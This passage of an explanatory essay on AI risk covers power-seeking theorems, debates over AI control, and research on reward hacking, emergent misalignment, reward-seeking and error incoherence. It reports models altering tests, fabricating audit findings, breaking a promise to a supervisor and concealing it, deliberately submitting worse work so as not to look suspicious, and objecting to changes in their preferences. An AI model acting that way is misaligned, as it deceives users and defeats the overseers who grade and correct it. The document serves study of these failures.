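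The law requires only that some harmless ways of behaving turn out better than others. But it guarantees less than its name suggests, because it shows only that a suitable proxy exists, and the one a company has written may not be suitable. For example, if people started with 7 units of x, "Maximise x" would do harm however weakly a system pursued it. The law also gives no way to work out where to set the limit before seeing the results.

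Developers already limit optimisation in similar ways. They can penalise a language model for moving too far from its original version during later training, or stop the training early. Marklund and colleagues regard both methods as limits on how much the agent learns about its environment. Limiting optimisation has a drawback, because people want very capable AI to do things they don't know how to do themselves. For instance, they could reward a system for curing cancer without having to explain how.

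The designer could also keep revising the proxy as the agent works. The agent could ask about outcomes it was unsure of, and the designer could correct it after seeing what it did. The theorem doesn't cover this, because it assumes that the designer fixes the proxy at the start. Marklund and colleagues hope that later work will establish when continual revision can avert catastrophe. Revision can help only if the agent lets people change its objective, and instrumental convergence gives some reason to doubt that a capable agent would.

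### Why most goals favour keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of that idea into mathematics. They wanted to settle whether the fear of power-seeking machines comes only from imagining that machines are like people, as LeCun and Pinker had suggested. The following decision tree, a simplified version of their own example, illustrates the main result:

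```
              left
         +----------- A (shutdown)
         |
start ---+
         |    right              +--- B
         +----------- hallway ---+
                                 +--- C
```

Suppose a robot can go left to A, where it is shut down, or right, where it can choose between B and C. It stays wherever it ends up. Its objective depends only on that final place, giving 3 points to one of the three, 2 to another and 1 to the last. A gets the 3 points in two of the six possible assignments, so a robot that plans perfectly goes left in two cases and right in four. The objectives aren't biased against shutdown, which is worth as many points on average as B or C. The robot usually goes right because two of the three places that could be worth the most are there.

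The proof starts with any objective for which going left is best and swaps the scores of A and B, which makes going right best. Every objective that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, and the objectives that rank C highest remain unpaired. Turner and colleagues use "most" to mean that, whatever scores we start with, at least as many of the rearranged versions favour right as favour left.

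The imbalance can be much greater in a larger environment. If shutdown is one of 1,000 places where a robot could end up, and the robot can reach any of the others by staying on, shutdown is the best choice in only one rearrangement in 1,000. Turner and colleagues apply the argument to the video game *Pac-Man*, in which ghosts chase the player's character through a maze. They keep the rules but replace the usual score with arbitrary ones. Under most of these scores, the player still does best by avoiding an immediate death, because a living player can reach thousands of other situations.

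"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. It measures an agent's power from a given position as the best score the agent could achieve from there, excluding the points for the position itself, averaged over many possible objectives. If scores are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one place forever has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers. Each further option adds less. An agent with nine places to choose from has a power of 0.90, and a tenth raises it only to about 0.91.

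The shutdown result applies to an agent that values the distant future as much as the present. If the robot cared only about its next step, and scores were random, it would be equally likely to go left or right. Grace similarly argues that someone who mainly wants to win their current timed chess game shouldn't spend the time acquiring resources for better chess in the future. She doubts that companies have much reason to give AI systems goals that reach a hundred years ahead, because people rarely plan that far.

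Turner and colleagues study agents that always find the best plan. A robot that couldn't see beyond the first junction would have no reason to prefer the hallway. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the argument to many ways of making decisions that don't always find the best plan, as long as changing a setting can redirect them towards different outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) concludes that most possible rewards would lead AI systems that learn to seek power, to the extent that they optimise the reward they were trained on. The coin-seeking agent shows why this condition matters, since it learned to pursue something other than what its training was meant to reward.

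### Objections to the power-seeking theorems

Turner and colleagues count every rearrangement of the scores equally, but engineers don't choose objectives at random. They could try to give A the highest score whenever an operator presses the off switch. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good objective, but suspect that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorem doesn't settle how hard this is, because it gives the proportion of possible objectives that favour an action, not the probability that a particular company's system will take it.

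The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined the same idea using decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence*. He supposed that an agent's desires were random and asked which choices it would tend to make. He found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires, and give it more options later. He didn't find a bias towards the other intermediate aims on Bostrom's list, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. Gallow concluded that the biases he found give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligent machines would probably cause a catastrophe.

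The decision tree is consistent with a preference for having more choices later, and it helps to explain how Gallow could find that preference without finding a general bias towards survival. The robot tends to avoid shutdown only because the other branch leads to more places. If the left branch led to five different rooms, and the robot shut down in whichever one it chose, most objectives would favour going left. In practice, shutdown usually closes off more possibilities than it opens, but this depends on the environment and has to be checked in each case.

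Going right also takes the robot no extra effort, whereas gaining power in the real world usually takes a lot. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most objectives. Grace gives a more familiar example. She would like some good romance, and ruling the universe might help, but taking it over is so difficult that it would be a ridiculous way to find a partner. The same is true of almost every human goal. She accepts that a takeover would probably be easier for an AI system than for her. But it would have to be easy enough to be the system's best plan, and a theorem about choices that take no extra effort can't show whether it would be. Capability makes the most difference here, because a more capable system can gain the same power with less effort.

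Even a system that gains power need not take it from people. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales mostly assumes that AI systems will acquire substantial power and asks whether humans would lose theirs as a result. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking would disempower others, and only conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. David Thorstad, another philosopher, argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* that this whole family of results does not establish that artificial agents are likely to seek power in a way that would disempower humanity.

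The theorems support Russell's reply to LeCun and Pinker, since a preference for keeping options open can arise from the layout of the environment alone. But they give much less support to predictions about real systems.

### The gorilla problem

If most objectives lead a sufficiently capable agent to seek power, its particular objective may matter little. Russell makes this point without mathematics in his comparison with gorillas. Campanella (2024), in *AI Risk Management Navigating Myths and Realities*, adds that the ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the human lineage by chance, whereas people now risk deliberately creating something that will outsmart them.

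Some writers call this the second-species argument. Humans control the fate of other species because they are more intelligent. If they build machines that are more intelligent still, those machines will control the fate of humans. The argument doesn't depend on the machines having a particular goal, just as the decline of gorillas didn't depend on a particular human goal. People cleared forests for farmland, timber and minerals, and nearly any other use of the land would have had a similar effect.

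Humans' greater capability gave them control over the gorillas' future, and human goals then determined what happened to the gorillas. Some groups survive today largely because people value them and pay for national parks and rangers. If the comparison holds for AI, a large enough difference in capability could be enough for people to lose control, and the machines' objectives would determine how badly things went afterwards. A benevolent machine that nobody could stop would still count as a loss of control under the EU and UN definitions.

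### How much intelligence achieves by itself

Grace doubts that humans came to dominate because each of them is so intelligent. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in 21st-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob can do this because people have shared and saved up knowledge over many generations and have developed better ways of coordinating, such as banks and the internet. A machine with the intelligence of one human, and nothing else, would be in much the same situation as Alice.

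Grace argues that we should not expect a machine somewhat more intelligent than a person to match what a whole society can do. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant scientists of the twentieth century.

She also points out that more intelligent beings often fail to take control of less intelligent ones. Elephants, for example, don't rule over gnats. People with an IQ of 130 earn modestly more than people of average intelligence, very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year. Money, allies, a good reputation and legal rights also help people gain power, and an AI system might have none of these. More intelligence brings no advantage in some tasks, such as noughts and crosses, where even a perfect player can't beat a careful human.

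The comparisons among people are weaker evidence than they seem. Two people with different IQs usually live in the same society, use the same technology and have the same number of hours in the day, whereas an AI system can also run faster than a person and in many copies. Grace recognises this when she says the outcome probably depends on how much thinking AI systems do in total. They probably couldn't take over the world if all of them together were slightly more capable than von Neumann, but they probably could if they were as capable as a million human civilisations.

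If people are powerful because they share knowledge and coordinate, as Grace argues, AI systems may have an even greater advantage than the argument from individual intelligence implies. Her best guess is that they will easily surpass humans at drawing on humanity's stock of information and at coordinating with one another. Her objection is stronger against the idea that a single, slightly superhuman machine would quickly take over. She ended her 2022 essay by calling existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, though she could not see why anyone would consider it overwhelmingly likely.

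### Power as the variable that matters

Grace observes that a person's power depends heavily on what society allows them to do, and that people may decide not to allow AI systems very much. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, centres on a similar idea. They argue that power matters, not intelligence, which they consider too poorly defined to compare across species on a single scale. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans have nearly the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but technology has given them enough power to change the planet's climate.

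Narayanan and Kapoor describe the worry about AI as two steps, in which greater capability gives AI systems more power and more power leads to a loss of control. They expect capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, so they see these two steps as the places to intervene. Those who fear superintelligence tend to assume that nobody can stop a very capable system from acquiring power, so they concentrate on making sure that it wouldn't use that power against people. Narayanan and Kapoor would intervene earlier, by limiting the power that capable systems acquire. For example, a company can give a system access only to the files and tools it needs for a task, however capable the system is.

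Like Pinker, Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to catch most dangerous objectives before they put a system in charge of anything important. If someone sent a robot to get paperclips as quickly as possible and it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. This is a good reason not to expect disaster from a system that misunderstands its instructions, but it is less convincing for a system like Bostrom's pi machine, which behaves well only until it has enough power to stop doing so. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading AI models have already shown some deception. They consider it an engineering problem, and argue that developers have an advantage because they can examine a model's internal workings, and that they can use other AI systems to help detect deception.

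They also doubt that AI will leave people far behind in most important tasks, because they think it should be compared with people who have AI to help them. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In their view, chance limits how well anyone can do these things, and humans are already close to the limit.

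The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It defends the idea of superintelligence by comparing intelligence with size. It may be hard to decide whether a long, thin snake is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet certainly is. Similarly, we may be unable to rank Mozart and Einstein by intelligence, but both were more intelligent than a tree shrew, and nobody could predict much about either of them without knowing that. The reply also sees no reason why forecasting ability should reach its limit at the human level. The best forecasters of 1980 were professional pundits. Researchers later identified amateurs who did better, and then found that teams using statistical tools did better still.

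The reply is persuasive about whether the concept makes sense, but it doesn't refute the distinction between intelligence and power. A foolish king may have far more power than a brilliant prisoner in a locked cell. The more important disagreement is about whether the restrictions on an AI system will still hold as the system becomes more intelligent.

The AI Futures Project thinks that limits on an AI's power suit the early stages, when AI is close to human level, and might work indefinitely if AI never advanced much further. It expects them to fail later, and explains why with a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens about Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency. A good password protects people from ordinary criminals, but no password will save someone Mossad is determined to kill. Intelligence agencies therefore don't rely on computer security alone. They also try to make sure that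 their employees are not working for the enemy, which is closer to checking objectives than to limiting access.

The AI Futures Project also doubts that people will be careful about granting access. Narayanan and Kapoor had found that institutions mostly use simple, decades-old statistical models for decisions with serious consequences for individuals. The AI Futures Project expects the most reckless users, not the most careful ones, to set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, although hospitals had mostly not arranged this. The figure shows how easily a general-purpose system can spread without an official decision. But a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion still decides on the treatment, so widespread use isn't the same as power in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

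The two sides also disagree about how to treat a danger that nobody has yet observed. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because further research might show that its true probability is zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the uncertainty. They contrast this with nuclear war, which they consider inherently unpredictable. The AI Futures Project finds the distinction unclear, since learning more about a government's plans could also change our estimate of the risk of war. It compares waiting for certainty about AI to the way some people dismissed the possibility of a pandemic in the early weeks of 2020 because it still rested on unproven assumptions.

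Narayanan and Kapoor's own case studies suggest that whether people limit the power of a technology depends on the industry. Self-driving car companies with a poor attitude to safety fell behind. Cruise, one of the more aggressive firms, had a licence revoked by California's regulators and lost its position to the more cautious Waymo. Social media companies use algorithms to choose what people see. It is very hard to prove that a particular algorithm caused a particular harm, so these companies had less to fear for their reputations. Competition pushed them to rely on the algorithms more heavily, and regulators were slow to act. The algorithms had little intelligence by the standards of this debate, and people always had the technical means to limit them.

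## How training produces unintended objectives, and how failures change with capability

Developers seldom program an objective directly into current AI models. They first train a model to predict text, and then use *reinforcement learning*, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a higher score. The score comes from a *grader*, which may be a set of automatic tests, a person or another AI model.

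Suppose a model given a programming task can either try to repair the faulty code, which passes the tests half the time, or alter the tests so that they always pass. At first it alters the tests on 1% of tasks. If each round of training strengthens a method in proportion to its average score, the odds of altering the tests double every round. The model alters them on 56% of tasks after seven rounds and 91% after ten.

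The engineers wanted working code and used passed tests as a proxy for it. Real training methods are more complicated, but they also strengthen whatever behavior scores well, including *reward hacking*, or earning a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. The economist Daron Acemoglu blames narrow training targets for the breaches by AI agents in 2026.

Capability matters even at this stage, because training can strengthen only what a model sometimes does. A model that couldn't find the test files would never be rewarded for altering them. A more capable model finds more ways to score well, including some the engineers would have forbidden if they had thought of them.

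*Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes this problem in a model trained to look for bad behaviour in other models. Rosu and Wang first scored each investigation by how concerning its findings were, then tried a pass or fail score on models in which they had planted a hidden behaviour. Under these scores, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it had not established. They then replaced the scores with a judge that compared two investigations of the same model, and added models with nothing to find. The resulting auditor matched a much more capable model and rarely raised false alarms. All the auditors started from the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so the difference in their behaviour came from the scoring.

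### Why a score doesn't determine an aim

A high score doesn't show why a model behaved as it did. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives the example of a program trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays, which learned to recognise the hospital that took the picture rather than the signs of the disease. This worked well on the training images, and the score didn't penalise it.

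It may be better to think of training as strengthening habits than as installing a goal. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) suggests describing language models by their "cognitive patterns", meaning computations inside the model that influence its actions. Patterns gain or lose influence during training. In a cleaning robot, one pattern might trigger a grabbing movement whenever rubbish appears in the middle of the robot's view. A robot could collect rubbish very reliably with a few dozen patterns like this one and have nothing that resembles a wish for a clean floor. It could instead have a single general pattern that works out what the robot's grader checks and does that.

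Chance can affect which patterns training reinforces most. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, which he calls mostly a toy project, Zhong (2026) had a small language model mark its own answers from 0 to 9, with no criteria, and used the marks as the reward. He ran the training 60 times, 30 with each of two ways of asking for the mark, always using the same starting model and the same prompts in the same order. The resulting models behaved very differently. Some claimed to have feelings, one became a party loyalist, and another learned to announce that it had produced a complete and well-structured draft that deserved full marks. Commercial developers use far more informative scores, which leave less to chance but rarely narrow the possible outcomes to one.

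### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that bad habits a model learns from training on a narrow task can spread beyond that task. They *fine-tuned* a finished language model, which means they trained it further on a smaller set of examples, in this case computer code with security flaws. According to the summary in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the model could then become broadly misaligned on open-ended questions about power, harm and social views, all unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

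This effect differs from a jailbreak, in which a user persuades a model to ignore its safety rules. The fine-tuned model can still refuse a directly harmful request while giving worse answers to open questions. Later researchers produced the same effect by fine-tuning Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. They could produce it with a single tiny add-on that adjusts a model's internal calculations in one direction.

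These experiments hold capability nearly fixed. A few thousand examples of flawed code don't make a model much better at planning, but they can change what it tends to do. One plausible explanation is that the model has learned from human writing that people who secretly sabotage code also behave badly in other ways, so training it to act like them in one way leads it to act like them in others.

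*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The effect was broad but uneven, with some questions drawing much worse answers than others. The researchers could partly predict which ones from the model's internal activity before the narrow training began. They also tried different training schedules, but found no strong example of one that taught the narrow task equally well with less damage elsewhere.

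The effect also occurs with reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), cited by Højmark and colleagues, found that rewarding a model for open reward hacking increased its misbehaviour in situations unlike its training. So a model that learns to cheat on programming tests may also misbehave in other tasks. Developers can reduce this spread by telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, which brings the rewarded behaviour closer to what they say they want. This method, known as inoculation prompting, helps only partly. Højmark and colleagues point to later work in which the model still generalised badly.

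Good behaviour can also generalise beyond the training scenarios. OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to train beneficial traits, and reported improvements on dozens of tests of aligned behaviour, including some in areas the training had not covered. The gains persisted under adversarial pressure. Training on a narrow set of examples can therefore shift a model's general tendencies for better or worse, depending on what the examples reward.

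A developer can also vary the goal without retraining the model. Lynch and colleagues (2025) put 16 models into a simulated company and compared scenarios with and without a goal conflict. Such a comparison can show whether a conflict changes a model's behavior. It reveals less about any aims the model acquired in training, because the experimenters supply the conflict.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

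Højmark and colleagues looked for such an aim. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it keeps track of its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. This is broader than reward hacking. A model might learn one trick for passing tests without keeping track of a grader.

A reward-seeking model is hard to recognise because it behaves exactly like a well-aligned one whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Similarly, two restaurants may both clean their kitchens, one because it cares about hygiene and the other because an inspector is due. An observer could tell them apart by convincing both that the inspector no longer cares about hygiene and seeing which still cleans.

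Højmark and colleagues did something similar. They invented thousands of news articles, memos and other documents and trained models on them until the models took their contents as true. In one test, the documents given to one copy of a model described an OpenAI grader that rewards single quotation marks in Python code, while OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. A second copy learned the reverse. The two kinds of quotation mark work equally well, so the model has no other reason to change its style. The measure is:

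gap = rate of single quotes when the grader prefers them − rate when the leadership prefers them

The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the grader, zero for one that ignores both parties, and −100 for one that always follows the leadership. The researchers usually report the result on a logarithmic scale, which allows fairer comparisons between initially rare and initially common habits.

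The documents needed to mention two parties with opposite preferences. In earlier trials with only one party, a model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain style, inferred that the leadership must support European law, and adopted the style. Stating the preference in the prompt would not have worked well either, because models sometimes recognised such a prompt as a test. One model chose the users' preference over the grader's because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice.

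The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at four stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They averaged the results over 14 programming tests. The gap in favour of the grader grew during the run, whether the other party was the users, the leadership or European law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the gap between them changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short Python tasks, but the evidence was mixed on some other tests.

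They then replaced quotation marks with something that matters. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it can't finish the task without it. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The following figures show how often the model broke its promise:

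| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one transcript, the late version recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs automatic tests and that admitting defeat would mean failing them. It made the promise and broke it without telling the user.

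The late version's two figures come close to a counterfactual test of the objective, because both copies came from the same model and were about equally capable but had read different things about the grader and the leadership. The difference between the early and late versions is harder to interpret, because further training made the model more capable as well as more attentive to its grader. Højmark and colleagues considered whether later versions might absorb the documents better or reason for longer, and concluded that neither explained the results. The small changes in the pairings without a grader support that conclusion. The table also doesn't show that the early model was more honest to begin with. Before it read any documents, it broke its promise considerably more than 40% of the time. The researchers suspect that the documents' many references to honesty made both copies more honest.

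A second scenario, in which the model had to falsify a report to succeed, showed a similar pattern. So did two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tests. On short Python tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points in one model, up from 33 before that training, and 15 in the other, up from 2. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so the results suggest that at least the first had acquired a broad tendency to please graders as well as a habit of editing test files.

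Højmark and colleagues also collect signs of reward-seeking from outside their own experiments. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos model gained access to the correct answers for a task and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The evaluation organisation METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its early submissions to extract information about secret tests.

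The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training still comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short tasks. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the growth with Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. The two training runs differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the original result, but it counts against assuming that any reinforcement learning will produce reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues had warned that their method took a lot of adjustment, and that a failure to find anything in a new model could be due to the documents rather than the model.

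### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

The example of the altered tests suggests one reason training runs might differ. Suppose training lasts 20 rounds, and two methods each score twice as well as honest work. One is a trick that works on a single kind of task and starts out 100 times rarer than honest work. The other is to work out what the grader checks and do that, which works on every kind of task but starts out 100,000 times rarer than honest work. If every round uses the kind of task the trick works on, both methods double 20 times relative to honest work, and the trick stays a thousand times more common than the other method.

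Now suppose the same 20 rounds cover ten kinds of task, each with its own trick. The odds of each trick double only twice, to 4 to 100. If a habit learned on one kind of task carries over to the others, the odds of the general method double in all 20 rounds, to about 10 to 1 in its favour. Varied tasks therefore make the general method the usual one, although it started as the rarest.

*Physics of RL* explores this idea with a more careful toy model and proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, reward-seeking can start out rarer and still win if the training is varied enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more or less common. Such measurements would let researchers test arguments that so far rest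 mostly on verbal reasoning and toy models.

If variety does favour reward-seeking, developers have a problem, because their usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong lesson is to train it on more varied examples, so that the wrong lesson no longer earns reward. That would have worked on the X-ray program, because images from many hospitals would have made the hospital useless as a clue. It may not work on a model that has learned to please its grader, because pleasing the grader is by definition rewarded in every training environment. But honest work also succeeds across environments, so training could favour that strategy too. If graders reliably rewarded honest work and caught every trick, a model would have less to gain from thinking about its graders.

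### Bias and variance

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misalignment of current models as still somewhat incoherent, even though models routinely take unintended actions to score well. A model might cheat on one attempt at a task but not on the next. Whether such failures become more consistent as models improve affects whether people should prepare for unpredictable behavior or for the danger that worries Russell and Bostrom, a capable system that steadily pursues the wrong goal.

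Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure the difference by giving models the same task many times. They divide a model's average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is how far the model's average result lies from the right one. *Variance* is how much its results differ from one another. Dividing the variance by the total error gives a figure between 0 and 1, which they call *error-incoherence*. Three imaginary delivery drones, each making four landings, show how it works:

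| | Metres beyond the target | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Drone B | 4, −4, 4, −4 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| Drone C | 3, −1, 3, −1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.8 |

Drone A always lands in the neighbour's garden, as if it were aiming there. Drone B is just as inaccurate, but it lands in a different place each time. Drone C is the most accurate of the three, yet its error-incoherence is much higher than Drone A's. A system can therefore become more accurate and more incoherent at the same time, because error-incoherence describes what kind of errors remain, not how many there are.

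Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. Tasks included multiple-choice science questions, repairs to real software and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 attempts per question. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that compares probabilities instead of distances, and they report that other versions gave similar results.

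The clearest finding is that the longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the more of their error came from variance. Difficult questions also take longer, so to separate length from difficulty, the researchers compared attempts at the same question that used more or less reasoning than usual. The longer attempts were more incoherent, although their accuracy was about the same. This is better evidence, but it doesn't establish that long reasoning causes inconsistency. On some questions, a short argument may lead to only one or two of the plausible answers, while a long one can lead to any of them.

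The results for capability were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. As size increased, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which means they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

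As expected, averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers combined, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging is useful for exam questions, but it can't correct an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a database.

### What the measure leaves out

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems working on complex tasks are more likely to fail unpredictably, in ways that resemble industrial accidents, than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an online response published soon afterward, objects that the technical definition of incoherence is uninteresting and that the researchers switch between it and the word's ordinary meaning.

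The complaint is partly justified. In ordinary speech, an incoherent person can't carry out a plan, but a model with high error-incoherence may carry out nearly all its plans and have no pattern to the few that fail. Low error-incoherence also doesn't imply a goal. If a model always gives the same wrong date for a battle, all its error is bias, but it has only learned a wrong fact.

The arithmetic for yes-or-no failures shows the difficulty. Suppose a model should never do something, and does it in a fraction p of attempts. With failures counted as 1 and successes as 0, the average squared error is p, the squared bias is p², and the variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error:

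p(1 − p) ÷ p = 1 − p

For a single task of this kind, error-incoherence is therefore the success rate, so a rare failure counts as incoherent whatever caused it. For the late version of o3 in the promise experiment, error-incoherence is 0.13 when the model believes its grader rewards finishing the task, and 0.91 when it believes the grader rewards honesty. Together, these figures suggest that the model often acts on what it thinks the grader rewards, and that this usually conflicts with honesty in the first case and coincides with it in the second. The second figure alone might suggest that the model has no consistent aim.

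The measure also depends on which result researchers record. A burglar who enters a different house each night is unpredictable if they record his location, but consistent if they record whether he takes other people's money. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with right answers because bias can only be measured against a target. This makes the measurements clear, but the measurements might not detect a model that pursued a different goal in varied ways.

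They also acknowledge a more important limit, which is that they did not test one of the two parts of bias. They divide bias further into the model's average departure from its training objective and the departure of that objective from what people wanted. They did not test the second part because they believe the objective was not meaningfully wrong in any of their tasks. They worry that where an objective is badly specified, this second part would make up most of the error as more capable models eliminated the other errors. On this reading, their findings don't conflict with the experiments on reward hacking, because a better optimiser makes fewer errors of its own but does not correct the errors in its score. For example, the resource-dividing machine that raised x to 10 had no variance, so all of its error was bias.

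Very long tasks could also favour bias, because random errors partly cancel out while a constant error accumulates. If each step takes a walker one metre left or right at random, and a slight slope also pushes her ten centimetres to the right each time, then after n steps her variance is n and her squared bias is 0.01n². The random part is larger for the first hundred steps, but after a thousand the variance is 1,000 and the squared bias is 10,000. The experiments found the opposite trend over the lengths they covered, so the errors of current models evidently don't behave like this walker's. Tests on exam questions and single software repairs don't show whether they would over weeks of work.

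### Preferences that become more consistent with scale

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models' preferences looked more coherent. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They made 23 models choose between two descriptions at a time. They repeated each question and presented the options in both orders, because a model may favour whichever comes first.

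A simple check is to look for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three options would form a cycle, since two of the eight possible patterns of choices are circular. In the largest models, cycles occurred less than 1% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues then tried to fit each model's choices to a single ranking. They gave every outcome an average value μ and a spread σ, and predicted the chance that a model would prefer x to y with this formula:

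P(x over y) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) ÷ √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

Φ converts the difference into a probability. If x is worth one unit more than y, and the square root also equals one, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. Such rankings predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. Larger models also valued a gamble at close to the average value of its possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their top-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

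Some of the rankings were disturbing. OpenAI's GPT-4o implicitly treated about ten American lives as worth one Japanese life, though it may deny this preference when asked directly. Larger models also objected more to futures in which their strongest preferences had changed, which resembles Bostrom's prediction that agents will try to keep their goals. Mazeika and colleagues note that this doesn't show present models actively resisting change. However, larger models were also more opposed to gaining power by force. More coherent preferences can be better ones, so coherence alone doesn't make a system dangerous.

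These results are compatible with those of Hägele and colleagues because the two groups measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues combined many answers to each comparison, which removed much of the variance before analysis. They also asked models to answer with a single letter, whereas Hägele and colleagues found that models become more inconsistent as they reason longer and take more actions. A model could rank outcomes consistently and still be unreliable at achieving any of them.

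Neither set of results shows what a model would do with real power. Choosing between two sentences has no consequences, and a model might produce a consistent ranking because it has learned a consistent picture of what AI assistants say. The promise experiment comes closer to measuring what a model does, since the model had to act to break its promise, but it was still a test.

### Failures that resemble accidents

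If failures do become more random, copies of a model will tend to fail in unrelated ways, so they are unlikely to work together against their operators. A model that abandons a bad plan halfway through also won't defend it. Comparing separate attempts would catch many errors before they did harm.

Random failures still matter when a system operates at a large enough scale. An agent that does something destructive on one task in 100,000 would probably pass a test of a thousand tasks. If its copies carried out ten million tasks a day, they would cause about a hundred such incidents daily, with no goal behind them. The damage from each would depend on what the agent could reach and on whether anything stopped the first error from setting off others, the way one fault leads to another in an industrial accident.

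## How a nuclear reactor runs out of control

A nuclear reactor's core has no intelligence or objective, yet people have lost control of one. The core can run out of control because fissions set off more fissions very quickly, and the heat they produce can speed up the reaction further.

A nuclear reactor's heat comes from *fission*. When the nucleus of a uranium-235 atom absorbs a neutron, it usually splits into two smaller nuclei and releases two or three neutrons, which can split further nuclei. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily than fast ones, so most reactors contain a *moderator*, such as water or graphite, to slow the neutrons down.

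The *multiplication factor*, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. The International Atomic Energy Agency's training manual *Introduction to Water Cooled Reactor Theory with the Micro-Physics Simulator Lite Edition* (2019) gives an example that starts with 1,400 fast neutrons. Some split nuclei before they slow down, which raises the number to 1,540. About 200 then leak out of the core or are absorbed by nuclei that don't split. Of the 1,340 that remain, only 696 end up in the fuel, and the water, control rods and other materials absorb the rest. Those 696 produce about two new neutrons each, which makes 1,400 again. So k is exactly 1, and the reactor's power stays constant.

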